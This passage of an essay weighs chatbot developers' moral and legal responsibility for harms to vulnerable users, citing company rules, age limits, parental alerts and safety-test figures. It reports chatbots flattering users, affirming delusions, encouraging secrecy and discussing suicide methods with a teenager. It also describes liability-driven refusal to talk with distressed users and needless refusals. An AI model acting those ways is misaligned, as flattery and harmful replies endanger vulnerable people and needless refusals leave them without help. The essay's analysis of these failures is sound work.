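Negligence law may suit these cases better, because a court could consider how carefully the developer tested the model before publishing it. A reasonable company should take more care over a release it can never recall. The benefits of open release also count, since researchers can examine the model and people can confide in it without a company storing what they say. But even a plaintiff with a good negligence claim may find that the developer is abroad, or that the person who removed the safeguards is anonymous and has no money.

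## What have the companies accepted as their own responsibility?

A company may be to blame for a user's injury even if the user can't find anyone able to pay compensation. Developers have partly accepted this responsibility by publishing rules for their chatbots and adding safeguards that no court had ordered. How much responsibility they should accept is a moral question.

### Are developers morally answerable?

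The case for holding developers responsible is based on their control, knowledge and profit. OpenAI decides how to train ChatGPT, what it remembers and when a conversation should end. The company can learn from test results and millions of conversations, while a user sees only the replies. It also earns money from people who keep coming back. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued in 1988 that people who benefit when their choices turn out well should also bear the losses when those choices turn out badly.

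Profit is a reason to make a company pay for an injury, but not to blame it. A company deserves blame if it knew of a danger, could have reduced it at a reasonable cost, and chose not to.

Developers can reply that adults are entitled to confide in a chatbot, even one that flatters them. Sam Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Adults' freedom to choose is a good argument against banning companion chatbots for them. But even the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defended people's right to take risks with their own lives, made an exception for choices that are not really voluntary because of ignorance or mental illness. A user who wants a warm chatbot has not thereby agreed to have a delusion confirmed, and the argument also does little to excuse a company when the user is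 15 years old.

A second defense is that nobody can predict what a model will write. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because their makers can't foresee or fully control what the machines do. But a developer that measures how often its chatbot encourages self-harm knows roughly how often to expect it, even if it can't predict in which conversations. An airline similarly knows roughly how often engines fail, but not which flight will lose one. The defense is therefore stronger for injuries that happened before anyone had measured the problem.

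Chatbots also help many people. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) describes Anthropic research that found people who discussed emotional problems with Claude tended to become more positive during the conversation. This is weak evidence of a lasting benefit, because flattery could have the same effect. Even a large benefit to most users wouldn't excuse a company for leaving out a cheap safeguard, or justify making the few who are hurt bear the whole cost. The United States compensates people injured by routine vaccines from a tax on each dose, without treating the manufacturers as wrongdoers. A similar fund would suit chatbot injuries in cases where the company had been careful.

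Families, doctors and health services may also have failed the person who died, but their failures don't reduce what the company should have done. If a father overlooks his son's despair, the company still ought to have stopped its chatbot from discussing suicide methods with the son. It is also hard for parents to notice a conversation they can't see, especially if the chatbot encourages secrecy. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for the shortage of therapists, but the shortage makes it easy to foresee that desperate people will turn to ChatGPT.

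### Rules for the chatbot

OpenAI's Model Spec instructs ChatGPT to help users rather than flatter them. In October 2025, OpenAI added that the model should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may be linked to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, is more ambitious. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" and engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Google's published guidelines for Gemini are mostly a list of content it should not produce, including instructions for suicide.

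The leaked Meta rules that alarmed the attorneys general in August 2025 come from *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls* describes them less precisely, as permitting sexual conversations with children.

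According to Reuters, the document also allowed chatbots to say that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because Meta had no policy requiring information to be accurate. Meta can't blame these rules on the unpredictability of its models, because its own staff wrote and approved them. The leak does not show how often Meta's chatbots gave such replies.

### Age limits, alerts and withdrawals

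The companies disagree about who should be using their chatbots at all.

| | Youngest permitted user | Main protection for minors | Product withdrawn or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 13 | Age estimation, a teen mode and alerts to linked parents | GPT-4o, removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 |
| Google (Gemini) | Under 13, with a parent's permission | Parental controls and stricter content rules | None known |
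| Meta (Meta AI and characters) | 13 | Parental controls and limits on romantic talk | AI characters, suspended for teenagers from early 2026 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 18 | Closes accounts it confirms belong to minors | None known |
| Character.AI | 13 | Age checks | Open-ended chat for minors, ended in November 2025 |

Anthropic has the simplest rule, which is that users must be adults. They have to affirm that they are, and Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* explains that software flags anyone who mentions being younger. A teenager can still get in by lying, and a company that bans minors has little reason to build parental controls for those who do.

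OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT but tries to give them a different version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users to the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's rules for that version prohibit the chatbot from talking romantically, claiming to have feelings, or fostering emotional dependence. But as Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out, teenagers can still make the chatbot warmer and more enthusiastic in its settings.

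Parents who link their accounts to their teenager's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in "limited high-risk situations", but they can't read the conversations. A teenager can unlink the account, but OpenAI then notifies the parents, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. Alerting parents without showing them the conversations is a reasonable compromise, since a teenager who expects a parent to read everything may confide in a less careful chatbot.

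OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that human reviewers examine conversations in which users plan to harm others and may refer imminent threats to the police. The company was not referring self-harm cases, which left adults in crisis more privacy. Instead, it tries to improve ChatGPT's replies. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it described a plan to move conversations that show acute distress to a model that reasons before it answers. In 2026 OpenAI also began using short safety summaries to carry signs of danger from one conversation to the next. Anthropic uses a small model that scans Claude conversations for suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with local helplines.

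Withdrawing a product is the most drastic safeguard, and it can hurt the people it is meant to protect. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing the model on a given day, which could be hundreds of thousands of people. A company that has let users become attached to a model owes them some warning before withdrawing it.

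On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban minors from open-ended chats. It first limited them to two hours a day, then reduced that limit until the ban took full effect on November 25. The ban came a year after Megan Garcia sued the company.

### OpenAI's 65 to 80 percent

OpenAI's best-known safety figures come from its October 2025 update to GPT-5. The company worked with more than 170 clinicians, wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and trained the model on them. It estimated that replies in real conversations fell short of those guides less often than with the version of GPT-5 released on August 15. The estimated reduction was 65 percent both for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems and for those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80 percent for those about emotional dependence.

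These are relative reductions, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. A 65 percent reduction would leave 3.5 poor replies in 100 if there had been 10 in 100 before, or about 1 in 300 if there had been 1 in 100. OpenAI also wrote the standards, and it warns that such rare conversations are hard to measure.

The clinicians found smaller improvements when they compared the update with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The update gave 39 percent fewer undesirable replies about severe mental illness and 42 percent fewer about emotional dependence on the chatbot.

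In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis and similar problems, the August version of GPT-5 met the new standards 27 percent of the time. Within about ten weeks, an update raised that to 92 percent. On emotional dependence, the score rose from 50 to 97 percent. OpenAI chose hard cases, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But a plaintiff injured that September, before the update, would find the improvement useful evidence that a safer design was feasible.

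### Newer models are not always safer

OpenAI now also tests its models in long simulated conversations. Another model plays a distressed user and adapts to each reply, and graders count the share of replies that follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these results:

| Replies that followed policy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.5% | 82.0% | 99.1% |
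| Emotional reliance | 98.5% | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, broke the self-harm policy in 14.4 percent of its replies, about six times as often as GPT-5.4. The test is deliberately adversarial, but it was the same for all three models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, scored higher than Sol in all three categories, although it may still score lower than GPT-5.4 on self-harm.

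OpenAI also estimated how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ordinary use, by having it rewrite the last reply in a sample of real conversations. Software judged that about 0.02 percent of the new replies broke the mental health rules, compared with 0.03 percent for GPT-5.5. Even a rate that low adds up. If a billion weekly users each received ten replies, the model would write

10,000,000,000 × 0.0002 = 2 million

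such replies a week. Some would be false alarms, and few would injure anyone, but a company of this size can't assume that a rare failure will never reach a vulnerable person.

Anthropic's results were also worse in longer conversations. In its December 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk of self-harm, but in 86 percent of longer scenarios. The older Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56 percent of those scenarios. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt that its own app uses.

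That omission matters because Anthropic sometimes relies on the system prompt to correct a problem in the model. When it released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the models' responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects. It addressed this largely by rewriting the system prompt on its own site. A company that builds an app on the same model through the API doesn't get that correction.

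### Has flattery declined?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported in the *GPT-5 System Card* that early measurements in real use showed 69 percent less sycophancy for free users and 75 percent less for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

Anthropic tests for sycophancy by having one Claude model play a troubled or deluded user for dozens of exchanges while another grades the replies. Its late 2025 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. But when Anthropic gave the newer models real conversations in which an older Claude model might already have been flattering the user, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10 percent of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 37 percent.

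Anthropic thinks Haiku did better because it had trained that model to push back more, which some testers found excessive. It had reduced this tendency in Opus to make the model friendlier. At least part of Opus's low score therefore resulted from a design choice, as a plaintiff's lawyer would surely argue. The choice may not have been wrong, since people may stop using a chatbot that argues with everything. Anthropic later reported that it had halved sycophancy in relationship advice between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by adding training data on personal guidance, and that sycophancy also fell in other kinds of advice.

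Progress in text does not always carry over to speech. OpenAI found that its new voice model, GPT-Live-1, followed the self-harm rules in 96 percent of difficult cases, up from 89 percent for the previous voice system, but its score on emotional reliance fell from 88 to 82 percent. Each company designs its own tests, so these figures can show whether its models are improving but not whether ChatGPT is safer than Claude.

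### What outsiders found

In late 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab. It found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but that all four consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions common among young people (Common Sense Media, 2025). In later tests, Common Sense Media (2026) reported better results for Anthropic's Claude, which offered crisis resources and persisted when testers tried to change the subject. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* rates Claude as moderate risk, and both ChatGPT 5 and Google's Gemini for children under 13 as high risk.

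The Youth AI Safety Institute has also carried out the most useful outside test of a company's promises. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts. The institute ran a set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary, and some protections worked less well than before the launch.

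The parental alerts also worked poorly. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. The delay may reduce false alarms, but a parent would reasonably expect an alert the first time a child described a plan to die. OpenAI's age estimation never moved the testers' adult accounts to the teen version, even after they told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

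The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to stop marketing it. That rating depends on the institute's own standards, such as a 95 percent pass mark for the most severe harms. The institute gets part of its funding from the AI industry, including some companies whose products it tests, but says its funders have no influence over its results.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of its tests for users under 18. Both results could be right, because OpenAI measured whether the model followed its rules for teenagers, while the institute tested the whole product, including the alerts and the age estimation. A reply can also avoid everything OpenAI prohibits and still fail to tell a frightened teenager where to get help.

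### What safety costs a company

A developer earns more when people use its chatbot often, whether it sells subscriptions or advertising. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had told staff the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and had set a goal of raising daily use by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, giving it another reason to want frequent use, although it says it does not optimize for time spent. Anthropic has promised to keep advertisements out of Claude, but it still earns money when a satisfied user renews a subscription.

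User satisfaction is a poor guide to safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* describes Anthropic's research on conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example when Claude confirms that someone's partner is manipulative without asking further questions. The researchers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in only about one in 1,300 conversations, but users tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more highly than others. OpenAI suspected the same weakness in its thumbs-up data in April 2025.

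Some safeguards have almost no effect on a chatbot's appeal. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them. Other safeguards do make a chatbot less appealing. The threat of lawsuits can give companies a reason to adopt those, but only if injured users have a realistic chance of winning.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard would prevent 50 serious injuries a year, each worth $10 million in court, and cost the company $100 million in lost revenue. It would prevent $500 million of harm, so it is clearly worth having. But if only 5 percent of injured users ever sue and win, the company would save just

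50 × $10 million × 5 percent = $25 million.

A company that cared only about profit would leave the safeguard out. It would break even on the safeguard if 20 percent of injured users won. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed in 1998 that courts correct for this by dividing the damages by the chance that an injurer has to pay, which here would mean $10 million / 0.05 = $200 million per successful case. American courts would be unlikely to allow that, because the Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. Bad publicity provides some of the missing incentive, since a famous lawsuit can drive away customers long before a verdict.

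### Fear of refusal and fear of records

Liability can also make a company too cautious. A conversation with a suicidal person who uses the free version brings in almost no revenue but could lead to an expensive lawsuit, and any benefit goes to the user, so the cheapest option for the company is to refuse to talk. Meta came close to this in August 2025, when it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources.

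The figures published so far do not show widespread refusal of harmless requests. In Anthropic's December 2025 tests, Opus 4.5 refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models. Neither result measures how a lonely person feels after getting a helpline number instead of an answer. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written as guidance for a $5 million research grant program, recommends counting both harmful replies and needless refusals as failures. Courts should do the same when they decide whether a company was careful.

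Some caution may be justified even when it annoys people. The commentary *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* criticizes details of OpenAI's October 2025 rules as blunt, but concludes that acting clumsily is better than not acting.

A company may also worry that its safety research will help the people suing it. A test that found a danger is strong evidence that the company knew about it, so the company's lawyers may prefer that nobody runs the test. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality, which Meta disputes. But not testing is also risky, because a jury can find a company careless for failing to test.

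In federal court, plaintiffs can't use a later safety measure to prove that a company was careless or that its earlier product was defective. California has a similar rule for carelessness, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court declined to apply it to strict product liability. If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, the Raines may be able to use OpenAI's October 2025 improvements as evidence that the earlier design was defective. Even the federal rule usually excludes only the improvement itself, not the internal study that led to it.

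Lawmakers could reduce companies' incentive to stay ignorant of risks by requiring tests, as Adam's Law will do for risks to children in California. A company gains much less from avoiding a test if the law requires one and an independent auditor checks it.

### Which promises can anyone enforce?

A company's internal rules can matter in court even though users generally can't enforce them. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that jurors may consider an organization's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The rules don't settle the question, because if they did, companies would have a reason not to adopt any.

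A promise to the public is easier to enforce, because the FTC and state attorneys general can challenge it as deceptive. A family could also base a claim on the parental alerts. Under long-established negligence law, someone who volunteers to protect another person can be liable for doing it carelessly if people relied on that protection. Suppose a mother stops checking on her son because OpenAI has offered to alert her, and no alert comes when he describes a plan to die. She could argue that the safeguard left him worse off than having no safeguard. OpenAI would answer that it promised alerts only in limited situations, so the exact wording of its promise would matter a great deal.

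New laws are making some voluntary measures mandatory. Anthropic has published a description of how it responds when someone reports that a user is at risk, including how it judges whether a suicide attempt may be imminent. California's SB 243 already requires companion chatbot operators to publish a suicide protocol, and it lets injured users sue over violations, which New York's law doesn't allow.

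OpenAI has also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed its 2025 restructuring. Under these commitments, a safety committee of its nonprofit parent can stop the release of a model. If OpenAI breaks them, the attorneys general can take it to court, but a bereaved family probably can't.

Product withdrawals are among the least secure commitments. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back once, and no law specifically prevents it from doing so again. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors will bind the app's buyer only if the sale terms, a court order or a statute requires it.
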